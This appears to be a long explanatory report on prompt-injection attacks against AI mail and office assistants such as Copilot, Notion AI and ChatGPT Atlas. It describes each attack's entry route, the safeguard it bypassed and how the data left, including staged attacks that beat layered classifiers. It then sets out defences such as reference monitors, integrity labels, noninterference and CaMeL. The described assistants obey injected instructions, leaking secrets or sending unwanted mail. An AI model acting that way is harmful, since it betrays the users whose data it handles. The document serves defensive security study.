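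Microsoft closed the sandbox route on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Depending on when Cato reported each flaw, the sandbox fix took four to seven weeks and the other two took twelve to sixteen. All three were faster than the five months for EchoLeak, but still slow for flaws that required nothing from the victim. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers and customers didn't have to do anything. Cato knew of no affected customers.

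Microsoft publicly rates the severity of the sandbox flaw at 8.6 out of 10, up from an initial 7.4. The records for the other two flaws were still empty when Cato published, so outsiders could not compare their severity. Antipov adds that agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

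Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence supports it for the first half of the attack. Eighteen months after EchoLeak became public, an unopened email could still control Copilot. In the second half, Microsoft had to guard more routes for getting data out than before. The new setting against outside email is off by default, but turning it on would probably have protected a company from all three attacks.

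### Email, web page or link

The table compares the attacks by how the attacker's instructions reached the assistant and how the data got out.

| Attack | How the instructions arrived | Safeguard passed | Exit path | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Mail | Email in a summary | CSP | Image address that submits a Google form | Patches from December 2025 to January 2026 |
| Reprompt | Link the victim clicks | Security software on company computers | Copilot session that continued after the chat closed | Fixed by January 2026 |
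| CoSnitch | Link the victim clicks, or a web page in a summary | Copilot's refusals | Prompt that tells Copilot to send data to the attacker | Patched on Microsoft's servers |
| SearchLeak | Link the victim clicks | Code block around the answer, CSP | Image request through Bing | Patched by June 2026 |
| ReLeak, image | Email that Copilot retrieves | XPIA protections, CSP | Image request through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
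| ReLeak, document | Email that Copilot retrieves | XPIA protections | Link in a saved file, which background software opens | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, sandbox | Email that Copilot retrieves | XPIA protections, network isolation | Direct request from a Python program | 17 September 2026 |

Reprompt and SearchLeak began only with a link, so they don't show that an assistant can be hijacked by the mail it summarises. Blocking outside email from Copilot's prompts would not have stopped them, since the victim could receive the link in any chat program. They are still relevant to a mail assistant because how the data gets out doesn't depend on how the instructions get in. SearchLeak needed a click to get its instructions into the prompt, but once Copilot had written the image code, the rest happened automatically. ReLeak got its instructions in through an email and sent the data out through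 Bing without a click.

### Why a draft can leak before anyone approves it

Many assistants write a draft and wait for the user to accept it, which should give the user a chance to stop an attack. PromptArmor found that Notion AI, the assistant in a program for notes and shared documents, let a draft edit take effect before the user had approved it.

An approval button controls only what happens after someone presses it. Suppose Nora asks her assistant to draft a reply to the trade-fair invitation, and the stranger's paragraph makes the assistant include an image whose web address contains the warehouse price. If the mail program displays images in drafts, it has to request this one from the stranger's server to show her the draft. That request sends the price to the server, which logs it before she reads the first line. Deleting the draft doesn't remove the price from the log.

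Saving a draft creates a similar risk. Programs often save text automatically, and other software may open the saved file to preview or index it. ReLeak's document route worked this way, with a file that nobody had opened or approved. Approval protects against leaks only if the program holds back every outside request until the user has decided, including requests from software that handles the saved copy.

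A saved draft can also carry an attack into later work. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes a technique that Håkon Måløy disclosed on 28 July. Måløy put instructions in a market analysis and asked Copilot in Word to draft a financial report. Copilot searched OneDrive for sources and used the analysis, although it was outside the folder that held the other sources. Copilot then changed the figures in the report and copied the instructions into it in small white letters. Word removes colour and font size before it sends text to the model, so the model receives the hidden instructions as ordinary text.

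Måløy then used the new report, without the original analysis, as the source for the next quarter's report. Copilot altered the figures again and copied the instructions into that file too. The second report's only source was an internal document, so a rule against outside files would not have excluded it, and someone tracing the error would not have found the attacker's file among the sources. The attack cannot spread by itself because a person has to start each new draft.

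Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and tried two repairs. It first blocked the wording of Måløy's instructions, then moved Copilot in Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy changed the instructions, and the full attack worked on the later GPT-5.6 a day after the second repair. The attack still worked in some form when he published, 144 days after his report. He advises users to check outside documents before giving them to Copilot and to check Copilot's writing before sharing or reusing it, but says customers cannot fully solve the problem.

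## Why small bypasses add up to a whole attack

Microsoft's first fix for Måløy's attack blocked the wording of his instructions, so he reworded them. Many of the filters that attackers have beaten since 2022 had the same weakness. They matched a form of text, such as a known phrase or a link in the usual notation, but many other texts could make the assistant or the browser do the same harmful thing. Copilot removed ordinary links, for example, but EchoLeak's reference-style links led to the same kind of server. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot refused a direct instruction in the ReLeak attacks but followed a version that looked like a routine business requirement.

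David C warns developers about filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Allow-lists avoid that problem, but those in Bard, Copilot and Superhuman failed because of services on the lists.

### The confused deputy

In SearchLeak, Bing's picture search worked as designed, but it sent a request on the attacker's behalf that the browser would have blocked. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker can get it to use powers that the attacker lacks.

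The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, and it overwrote the billing records.

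Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission for a different purpose. Similarly, attackers could use Google Forms to steal mail from Superhuman only after Superhuman put docs.google.com on its allow-list.

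An attack like SearchLeak uses two confused deputies. Copilot reads the mailbox with the employee's access but follows the attacker's instructions, and Bing then carries the data out. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can rewrite a compiler to specify whose authority each request uses, but a model can't reliably distinguish a stranger's instructions from Nora's.

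Tymshare's engineers first tried to solve the problem by adding more rules. Each rule that allowed a new kind of access made some previously safe program unsafe, and each restriction broke a program that people needed. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He came to prefer a system in which a program receives a separate token, called a capability, for each file. The capability identifies the file and grants access to it.

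### How allow-lists failed on the web

Seven years before the attack on Bard, Google researchers measured how often allow-lists fail because of the sites they allow. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched an index of about 106 billion web addresses and found CSPs on 1,680,867 hosts. Removing duplicates left 26,011 different policies. They studied rules about scripts, the programs that run inside a web page, and not rules about images. If an attacker finds a way to insert code into a page, a good CSP should stop the browser from running it.

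Automated checks found a way around 94.72% of the policies. Many of these had basic mistakes, such as allowing any script written directly into the page, so the figure is weak evidence against allow-lists themselves. The 2,437 stricter policies that avoided the most obvious mistakes are more informative. Weichselbaum and colleagues could still bypass 51.05% of them, mostly because of an unsafe host on the list. Of all 26,011 policies, 75.81% listed at least one unsafe host. Fourteen of the fifteen domains that sites listed most often were unsafe, two of them only in combination with another risky setting.

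The owners of these domains had usually done nothing wrong. Many offered a service that returns data as a script and lets the caller choose the function name at the start of that script. An attacker can supply a command instead of a name, and the browser runs it because the script comes from an approved domain. The owner has little reason to change the service, since it does them no direct harm, and may not know that other sites have approved the domain.

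Very short lists were fairly safe, but the median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies that long. Lists also tend to grow. In 2015, Google made five major changes to the policy for its Google Maps Activities application while trying to keep it as restrictive as possible. The list grew to 15 long entries and still had to include at least one unsafe service. Copilot's list of image sources was about twice as long as Google's when Aim examined it.

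Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody could keep such a list secure for a complex application. They proposed that a site mark each of its own scripts with a random, single-use token that an attacker cannot guess. This permits individual scripts rather than everything on a domain. The signed image addresses that Reddy and Gujral suggested for Copilot work similarly. The 2016 percentages don't apply to image rules, because stealing data through an image requires a different kind of unsafe service. But both problems come from allowing whole domains, and "*.google.com", which is similar to the entry that let data out of Bard, was already on 22% of the policies.

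### Flaws that look harmless alone

A check can also run too late. In SearchLeak, Copilot's code block wrapped the answer after the browser had already requested the image. Developers often accept this kind of risk for speed. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on layered filters, describes how a filter can read a model's answer either whole or in pieces as the model writes it. Reading in pieces lets the user see text sooner, but the start of a harmful answer may get out before the filter reacts. Reading in pieces also makes one kind of trick harder, because the filter sees the harmful part before any text the attacker has added at the end to mislead it.

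The late code block let image code reach the browser, and Bing's place on the CSP's list gave that code a route to an outside server. Either flaw alone would have done little damage. Varonis writes that each might have seemed manageable by itself. A team that reviews only its own layer can find a real flaw and reasonably decide that it isn't urgent because another layer covers it. Microsoft made this kind of decision in 2024 when it rated Rehberger's invisible characters as low severity.

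Weichselbaum and colleagues describe a CSP as a back-up for when the main defence fails. On an ordinary website, the main defence is careful programming, which should rarely fail. In a mail assistant, it is a classifier that an attacker can often get past by rewording an email, so the CSP is needed much more often than its designers may have expected. ReLeak's sandbox route undermined another such assumption. Anyone who relied on Microsoft's guarantee for the sandbox had little reason to inspect the programs that Copilot ran there.

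New features add routes that the existing guardrails don't cover. PromptArmor got mail out of Superhuman through web search, and ReLeak used Copilot's ability to create files. A CSP covers neither route. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Cato's researchers as saying, "As Copilot gains more ways to act, that familiar weakness gains more ways out." Even if a vendor has three guardrails on the image route, an attacker who uses a new feature with a single guardrail has to beat only that one.

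### A million attempts or three hundred

The usual argument for layers is that their failure rates multiply. Suppose an assistant has three guardrails, and each lets through one attack in a hundred. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

so an attacker who sees only the final result needs a million attempts on average.

Now suppose the attacker can test each guardrail separately. Finding a trick that beats the first takes about a hundred attempts. The attacker keeps that trick and varies the rest of the email until it also gets past the second, which takes another hundred, then does the same for the third, for a total of about three hundred. With *n* guardrails that each pass a share *p* of attempts, the average number of attempts falls from 1/*p*^*n* to *n*/*p*, because the attempts needed for each guardrail add instead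 of multiplying.

The attacker can do this without separate access to each guardrail, as long as they can see which one stopped an attempt. An email that fails at the second guardrail must have passed the first.

The lower figure assumes that the attacker gets this feedback and that the tricks still work when combined. If each new trick has an even chance of spoiling each earlier one, the second guardrail takes 200 attempts and the third takes 400. The total rises to 700, which is more than twice as many as before but still far below a million.

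McKenzie and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford tested both assumptions. They built a system to stop users from getting dangerous information, with one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer. The attacker in their tests was therefore the user, not a stranger writing an email, but the researchers note that their results also bear on layered defences against prompt injection.

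The researchers first tried an existing attack that rewords a request to make it more persuasive, but it never succeeded against their best system on a set of clearly harmful requests. They then developed a trick against each part of the system in turn, using information about which part had blocked each attempt, and combined the tricks. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of the requests, with up to 40 rewordings of each. The classifiers were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which the researchers considered impractical for most products, so a commercial version would probably have been easier to beat.

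The tricks did interfere with one another. Against a model with no classifiers, the combined attack did worse than persuasion alone. The 71% came from the best of four combinations, and the other three did worse even though each of their parts had worked separately.

A stranger who emails Nora gets almost no feedback from her assistant, but can get much more by practising on a test account. There, the stranger can see when the assistant has removed a link from its answer, and can check the browser's record of images the CSP blocked. In Ravia's account of EchoLeak, the researchers learned from each partial success which obstacle was left.

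McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which part of the system blocked a request. An assistant could word all its refusals alike and run every check even after one has failed, so that attackers can't identify the part from the response time. At the time of their study, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 disclosed this information, and attackers could infer it for OpenAI's GPT-5. Hiding it would push the effort an attack requires back towards the higher figure. This is harder with a safeguard such as a CSP, because the browser must be able to read it.

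### When one trick beats several layers

The figure of a million also assumes that the guardrails fail independently. Suppose instead that one email in a thousand has a quality that gets it past every guardrail, such as reading like an ordinary request between colleagues. Each guardrail still lets through one email in a hundred overall. The table shows the average number of attempts an attacker would need.

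| Guardrails | Independent, attacker sees only the final result | Independent, attacker can test each one | Shared weakness, attacker sees only the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 925 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 999 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 | 1,000 |

When guardrails share a weakness, the second one helps a good deal, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. The attacker can benefit from this without any feedback. Testing each guardrail separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still stop 99% of attacks.

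Guardrails for mail assistants are likely to share weaknesses because several of them are language models or classifiers that judge the same email by its wording. Narisetty and colleagues note that a model used to screen for injections can itself be vulnerable to them. In Microsoft's email contest, more teams beat all four defences together than would be expected if the defences failed independently, which hints at shared weaknesses.

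McKenzie and colleagues found more direct evidence when they developed tricks against classifiers built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and used them against classifiers built on Google's Gemma 2. The attack succeeded on 33% of the harmful requests, although the two systems used different models and instructions. The researchers saved time by testing which tricks worked on separate parts of the target system. They think an attacker without access to those parts could have made the same selection by trying pairs of tricks on the whole system.

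Allow-lists at different companies share weaknesses. In the 2016 study, unsafe services on ten domains were enough to bypass 68% of the policies. Fixing those ten would have helped very little, since other hosts on the lists would still have left 66% of the policies open to attack.

### What layers are good for

Security engineers call using several safeguards defence in depth. It is also called the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The model suits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker looks for the holes and lines them up on purpose.

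Even so, McKenzie and colleagues concluded from their own successful attack that defence in depth works. Their classifiers had stopped all the ordinary attacks that sought answers to the most harmful requests, and most people who try to misuse an assistant will not spend weeks studying it. Layers also increase the computing a skilled attacker needs. Developing the combined attack took 507 hours of computing on H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips.

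Layers can also expose an attack before it succeeds. David C expects attackers to need practice, so he advises companies to log what the model reads and writes and to investigate failed tool calls. A site can also ask browsers to report whatever its CSP blocks, including image requests that would otherwise succeed unnoticed. If an assistant tries to load an image from an unknown server, it has probably read an injection, and a company that gets the report can look for the email behind it.

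Layers also give the vendor more time to fix flaws. An attack that needs three flaws fails as soon as the vendor repairs one, so the vendor can fix the easiest first and the others later.

Layers provide these benefits if they fail for different reasons, if somebody reads the alarms, and if the company can accept an occasional successful attack. A filter that stops 99% of mass-mailed injections prevents a lot of trouble, but it is much less useful to Nora's company if the seller of the warehouse wants one number and has a month to find it. David C advises against using a language model at all in a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

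Detection works less well if the attacker practises in their own test account, because Nora's company then sees only the email that works. Microsoft or Google could notice the failed attempts, because the assistants run on their servers, but they would have to pick them out from the activity of millions of legitimate users.

More layers also mean more false alarms, which add up much as the attacker's effort does. If three independent filters each flag 5% of harmless emails, together they flag about 14%, or nearly six of Nora's forty messages each week. To add filters without flagging so much harmless mail, a vendor has to make each one more lenient.

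### Automated search

An attacker cares about the cost of these attempts, not just their number. Writing and testing three hundred emails by hand is a lot of work, but if software does it for one cent per attempt, three hundred attempts cost €3 and a million cost €10,000. The seller of a warehouse might pay that much to learn that the buyer will go up to €4.2 million. The seller couldn't send Nora a million emails without anyone noticing, but could try them on a test account and send her the one that worked.

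Cato's researchers already used AI agents in this way to find ReLeak. Software can also search allow-lists for unsafe services. In 2016, long before current AI models, Weichselbaum and colleagues used an automated search to find 194,908 domains with the script service described above. Faster searching also reduces how long layers delay an attacker. Microsoft needed weeks to close each ReLeak route, whereas Måløy had his attack working again a day after Microsoft's second repair.

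Vendors can use the same methods, and they have the advantage of being able to read their own code, see every layer's decision and rerun all known attacks after each change. This should work best where there are few possible bypasses. A vendor with four servers on its allow-list can examine every service on them and remove any that passes data on. It can't examine every way of wording an email, so even if it finds and blocks ten thousand successful injections, an unknown number remain. Narisetty and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that a defence which weakens under repeated attempts reduces incidents but "does not bound them".

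## What a defence would have to guarantee

A defence that limits the damage no matter how often an attacker tries has to meet a stricter standard than the filters described so far. How those filters failed suggests six requirements.

1. The guarantee covers effects and doesn't depend on the wording of the input. Aim got EchoLeak past Microsoft's classifier by addressing the email to a person. However an attacker words the email, the theft still needs something to leave.
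2. It holds even if the model obeys the attacker completely. Adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve defences tested in 2025 more than 90% of the time, and the best models of 2026 still fail occasionally.
3. One check covers every exit path, including displayed images, saved files and background services, and it runs before anything leaves. ReLeak got data out by all three of these routes or their equivalents, and SearchLeak's image request left before Copilot's safeguard ran.
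4. The check is small, deterministic and outside the model. In 2022 Marco Buono's injection simply told the checking model to report that nothing had happened.
5. Provenance follows the data into summaries and drafts. Håkon Måløy's attack spread to a second report whose only source was an internal file.
6. A path that nobody foresaw is closed by default. Copilot's link redaction removed the links it recognised and let the rest through.

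Most of these ideas are about fifty years old.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusion that no commercial system could allow this safely. Designers of these systems had planned for accidents, but a hostile user could write a program to take control of the operating system. Developers who added security techniques piecemeal could not tell whether they had covered every part that needed one. Teams hired to break into such systems had always succeeded. Even if a team failed, Anderson wrote, the system's security would still be unknown.

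The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer to show how a system can fail this standard. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and the hardware suspended that check while most of the operating system ran. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

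SearchLeak exploited a similar gap. Copilot's CSP checked the browser's request to Bing but not Bing's request to the attacker. Under Anderson's rule, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. That would make Bing's picture search part of Copilot's security mechanism, although nobody had designed it for that.

Narisetty and colleagues describe several recent defences as reference monitors that check an assistant's tool calls. Such a monitor can stop the assistant from sending an email, but it would miss an image in a summary because the browser requests the image without a tool call. The software that displays answers therefore has to consult the monitor too.

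### Permission by default

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, as warnings rather than absolute rules. One is to base access on permission instead of exclusion. A mistake in a list of permitted things usually blocks something legitimate, and a user soon complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through and goes unnoticed in normal use. Copilot's redaction missed reference-style links, which is a mistake of the second kind. Employees had no reason to report it, so the gap stayed open until researchers went looking for it.

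The same reasoning supports keeping the check small. Ordinary use doesn't reveal unwanted paths, so someone has to inspect the check's code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that different users share, since each one is a possible route for information between them. Google Forms was such a route in the attack on Superhuman. An allow-list of reputable companies does not protect against this, because reputable companies often run the services that everybody shares.

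A mail assistant needs what their glossary calls "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. Once a model follows a stranger's instructions, it is in effect the stranger's program running on Nora's mail.

### Biba's integrity levels

A reference monitor needs a policy to enforce. In 1977 K. J. Biba, who worked at the American research organisation MITRE, published several policies for protecting information from improper changes. Each program and file has an integrity level, which represents how far others can trust it. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its level then falls to that of the least trustworthy file it has read:

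new level of program = min(level of program, level of file).

The program may then change only files at or below its new level. Biba proved that if information passes from one file to another through any chain of programs, the last file's level cannot be higher than the first's.

David C recommends a similar rule for language models, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that has read the trade-fair invitation would have only the stranger's privileges, so it could not send mail in Nora's name. Narisetty and colleagues apply Biba's policy in much the same way, and allow a privileged action only if a trusted source, such as the user, endorses it.

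Biba found the low-water mark policy awkward because a program that reads one untrustworthy file can lose the ability to change files it needs, and must restart to recover. Under this policy, Nora's assistant would lose most of its powers every time it summarised her mail. Biba's strict policy forbids programs from reading less trustworthy data, which would rule out a mail assistant that reads messages from outside the company.

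In another version, a file's level falls when a less trustworthy program changes it. Biba thought this rule poorly suited to computers, because it reveals improper changes without preventing them, and careless use could reduce every file to the lowest level. But the rule would have given Måløy's documents the lasting mark they lacked. His first financial report would have taken the low level of the outside market analysis, and so would the next quarter's report.

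These labels record where information came from, not whether it is true. Purdue University's *Integrity* points out that a program can leak only secrets it has read, but can introduce bad data even if it has read none. An assistant may get a figure wrong without an attacker, so an integrity policy always requires some trust in the program.

### Noninterference for actions and for secrets

Biba's levels restrict what programs may do. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined what such restrictions should achieve and called it noninterference. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one security domain doesn't interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the output the other later receives. If you deleted everything the first domain did and ran the system again, the second should receive exactly the same output.

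According to Purdue University's *Noninterference*, Goguen and Meseguer kept the security policy separate from the model of the system, so a verifier can check whether the system satisfies the policy. This separation is useful for an assistant built around a language model, because developers can specify what must not happen without explaining how the model reaches its answers.

A mail assistant needs two versions of the definition. Let *u* be the stranger's text and *s* a secret in the mailbox. Everything else stays the same, including Nora's request and the model's random choices. Let *A*(*u*, *s*) be the actions the system takes and *V*(*u*, *s*) everything the attacker can observe.

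Noninterference for actions means that changing the untrusted text changes no action:

*A*(*u*, *s*) = *A*(*u*′, *s*) for every *u*, *u*′ and *s*.

A defence must guarantee that replacing a stranger's paragraph addressed to the assistant with unrelated text, such as a soup recipe, would not change the requests the assistant makes, the files it saves or the messages it sends.

Noninterference for secrets means that changing the secret changes nothing the attacker sees:

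*V*(*u*, *s*) = *V*(*u*, *s*′) for every *u*, *s* and *s*′.

A defence would have to guarantee that, whatever the stranger wrote in the email, the log on the stranger's server would be the same if the finance director's limit were €3.9 million instead of €4.2 million.

An attack can break the rule for actions without stealing anything. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found against its browser agent. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read a malicious email in the user's inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

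Secrets can also leak without an injection, an image or a suspicious address. Suppose Nora lets her assistant automatically decline any offer above the finance director's limit. The seller can make repeated offers and learn from each response whether the offer was above the limit. Ten responses distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities, enough to find a limit below €8 million to the nearest €10,000. Noninterference for secrets forbids this because *V* includes whether a reply arrives as well as what it contains.

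### The weaker rule a summariser can meet

A summariser can't satisfy noninterference for actions if showing the summary counts as an action. If the trade fair moves from May to June, a useful summary of the invitation has to change. A summary that stayed the same whatever the stranger wrote would contain no information from the stranger's email.

The assistant can meet a weaker rule if its designers separate the words on Nora's screen, *T*, from all other effects, *E*, such as network requests, saved files, sent messages and changes to settings. The stranger's text may change *T*, but

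*E*(*u*, *s*) = *E*(*u*′, *s*) for every *u*, *u*′ and *s*.

This works only if displaying *T* has no side effects. The mail program has to show the summary as inert text, or load only images that it chose without using the mail. The summary can include the price and still fully meet the rule for secrets, because the stranger can't see Nora's screen.

The system's design can establish either rule, but testing can't. If the part of the system that determines the effects never receives the stranger's text, directly or through the model's output, the text can't change them. CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps untrusted text out of the plan in this way, while FIDES and Progent put labels or permission checks around the assistant.

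The weaker rule doesn't ensure that the summary is true. Narisetty and colleagues note that checks on actions don't stop a document from producing a misleading summary. A false summary could still lead Nora to cancel the warehouse purchase herself.

### The requirements in Nora's mailbox

Suppose Nora asks for her weekly summary from an assistant that meets all six requirements. Before the model reads any mail, her request limits the assistant to reading the inbox and showing her text. The model then reads the trade-fair invitation and does everything the stranger asks.

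The model writes an image address containing the price. The display software runs the check before making any request, and the check blocks every address the model wrote. This holds whether the model uses ordinary Markdown, the reference form or HTML, and even if the address belongs to Bing. Nora may see some odd text at the end of her summary, but the stranger's server receives nothing.

Next, the model tries to save a document containing a link, as in ReLeak. The check blocks this because a summary doesn't require a new file. If Nora had asked for one, the file would keep the stranger's label, and any program that indexed or previewed it would have to run the check before opening its links. This is probably the hardest part to build, since it involves every service that handles the file. The model also can't use a new feature until someone writes a rule permitting it.

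A draft reply to the stranger raises a different problem, because Nora may send it outside the company. If the finance director's message was in the prompt, a check based on provenance has to treat the draft as confidential, even if it appears to say only that Nora will attend, because the price could be encoded in the choice of words or in invisible characters. The simplest solution is to generate the reply from a separate prompt that contains only the invitation and Nora's instructions, so that the model has no price to leak. If the reply does need internal information, Nora has to approve the exact text, including any invisible characters, before it is sent.

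All of this depends on labelling each message correctly when it arrives. Narisetty and colleagues found that every system they surveyed left this step underspecified. The rules for outside text would not apply to a forwarded invitation that the assistant labels as internal, or to a stranger's text that Nora pastes into a request.

### If injection can never be fully prevented

One objection is that people who work on prompt injection don't expect a complete solution. David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts it will ever be completely fixed, and in December 2025 he warned developers to beware of products that claim to stop it. Two weeks later OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and said its nature made deterministic guarantees "challenging".

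Their doubts about detection are well founded. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. In the researchers' tests, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. OpenAI writes that filters usually miss such emails because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

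But a guarantee about consequences doesn't require anyone to recognise the lie. David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, and to assume that an attacker might gain direct use of every tool the model can call. By March 2026 OpenAI was also recommending limiting the impact of successful attacks. It compared an AI agent to a customer service worker who is allowed to give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system caps the refunds. A cap works well for money, but a cap on outgoing data would not protect Nora's price, which is only seven digits long.

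OpenAI has built a more specific safeguard for web addresses, described in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if an independent index has already found that exact address on the public web. The index has no access to users' conversations, so it is unlikely to contain an address that someone has just made up to carry Nora's price. If the address isn't in the index, ChatGPT looks for an alternative or warns the user. OpenAI rejects lists of trusted sites as a complete solution, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere.

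This check concerns an effect and doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. It still doesn't guarantee noninterference for secrets, because the choice between public addresses can carry information. If an attacker published a separate page for each letter, as Rehberger did with images in 2023, and the index recorded them all, each address would pass the check, and the order of the requests could spell out a secret. OpenAI claims only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself and treats the check as one layer among several.

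Some useful tasks can't meet even the weaker rule for summaries. If Nora asks her assistant to add any meeting requests in her mail to her calendar, a stranger's email is supposed to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this area. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each action, but an attacker can try to mislead the user too, and people who see many requests stop reading them. Nora's request can still limit the damage if it fixes a set of permitted effects, *P*, before the model reads the mail, and the check always keeps *E*(*u*, *s*) within *P*. If *P* contains only private calendar entries, with no invitations to other people and no links that load automatically, the stranger can fill her calendar with false appointments but can't use it to send out the price.

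## 2023 to 2025: keeping untrusted text out of the plan

For an assistant to decide what it will do before it reads the mail, the part that plans must never see the mail. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, such as search or email. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Willison assumes an attacker could take control of the quarantined model at any time.

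An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between the two models. It stores each piece of text under a name and gives the privileged model only the name. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, which the controller stores as `$VAR1`. The next command is to summarize `$VAR1`, so the controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The last command is to show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model plans the whole task without reading the email or the summary.

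If the email contains an order to forward the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything. Willison made one exception to the separation, which is that the quarantined model may pass the privileged model an answer from a fixed list of categories if the controller confirms the answer is on the list. The privileged model must never see the quarantined model's free text, because it could carry a further injection.

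Willison also saw that output shown on screen could still leak private data. If the quarantined model reads private data alongside a stranger's text, its output must contain no outgoing links or images. Even then, an injection might persuade the user to copy a block of encoded text into the attacker's website. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One mistake in a later feature could also let untrusted text reach the privileged model and undo the protection.

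### The attacker can still choose the values

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in the design. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, get the name and address from them, fetch the document and send it.

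But the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so anyone who can plant text in the notes can make it return a different address. The assistant then follows the user's plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

Programmers distinguish a program's control flow (which steps it takes and in what order) from its data flow (the values that pass between steps). Willison's design protects the control flow, but the attacker in this example changes only a value.

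### How CaMeL runs a plan

The DeepMind researchers built CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to protect both. It keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes a complete program before anything reads the user's data, instead of issuing orders as it goes. The program is in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models write well.

A custom interpreter then runs the program step by step, and only the interpreter can call tools. The program calls the quarantined model as a function, giving it a text and a question, and the model has to answer in a required format, such as an email address.

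The interpreter attaches tags to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, describes two kinds: Sources records where a value came from, and Readers records who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they label data, while the capabilities Hardy preferred grant access to a file. The interpreter also tracks which values went into each new one, so their tags carry over to it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model that covers this design and includes a noninterference theorem, gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts an address from an email. The address is still marked as untrusted when it reaches the "to" field of the reply.

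Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its inputs and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason. A policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient who is permitted to read everything in the message. If the policy denies the call, the system can ask the user to decide.

The design also has a privacy benefit. Reading an email is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planning model would then see the user's requests but not the mail.

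### A summary and a reply in Nora's mailbox

For Nora's weekly summary, the planning model might write this program:

```
mail = get_emails(days=7)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", mail)
show(summary)
```

The trade-fair invitation can't add a fourth line to the plan. The quarantined model reads the stranger's paragraph and may obey it, but it can only return text. The summary draws on all forty messages, so only someone allowed to read all of them should see it. That person is Nora, and the policy lets her see it.

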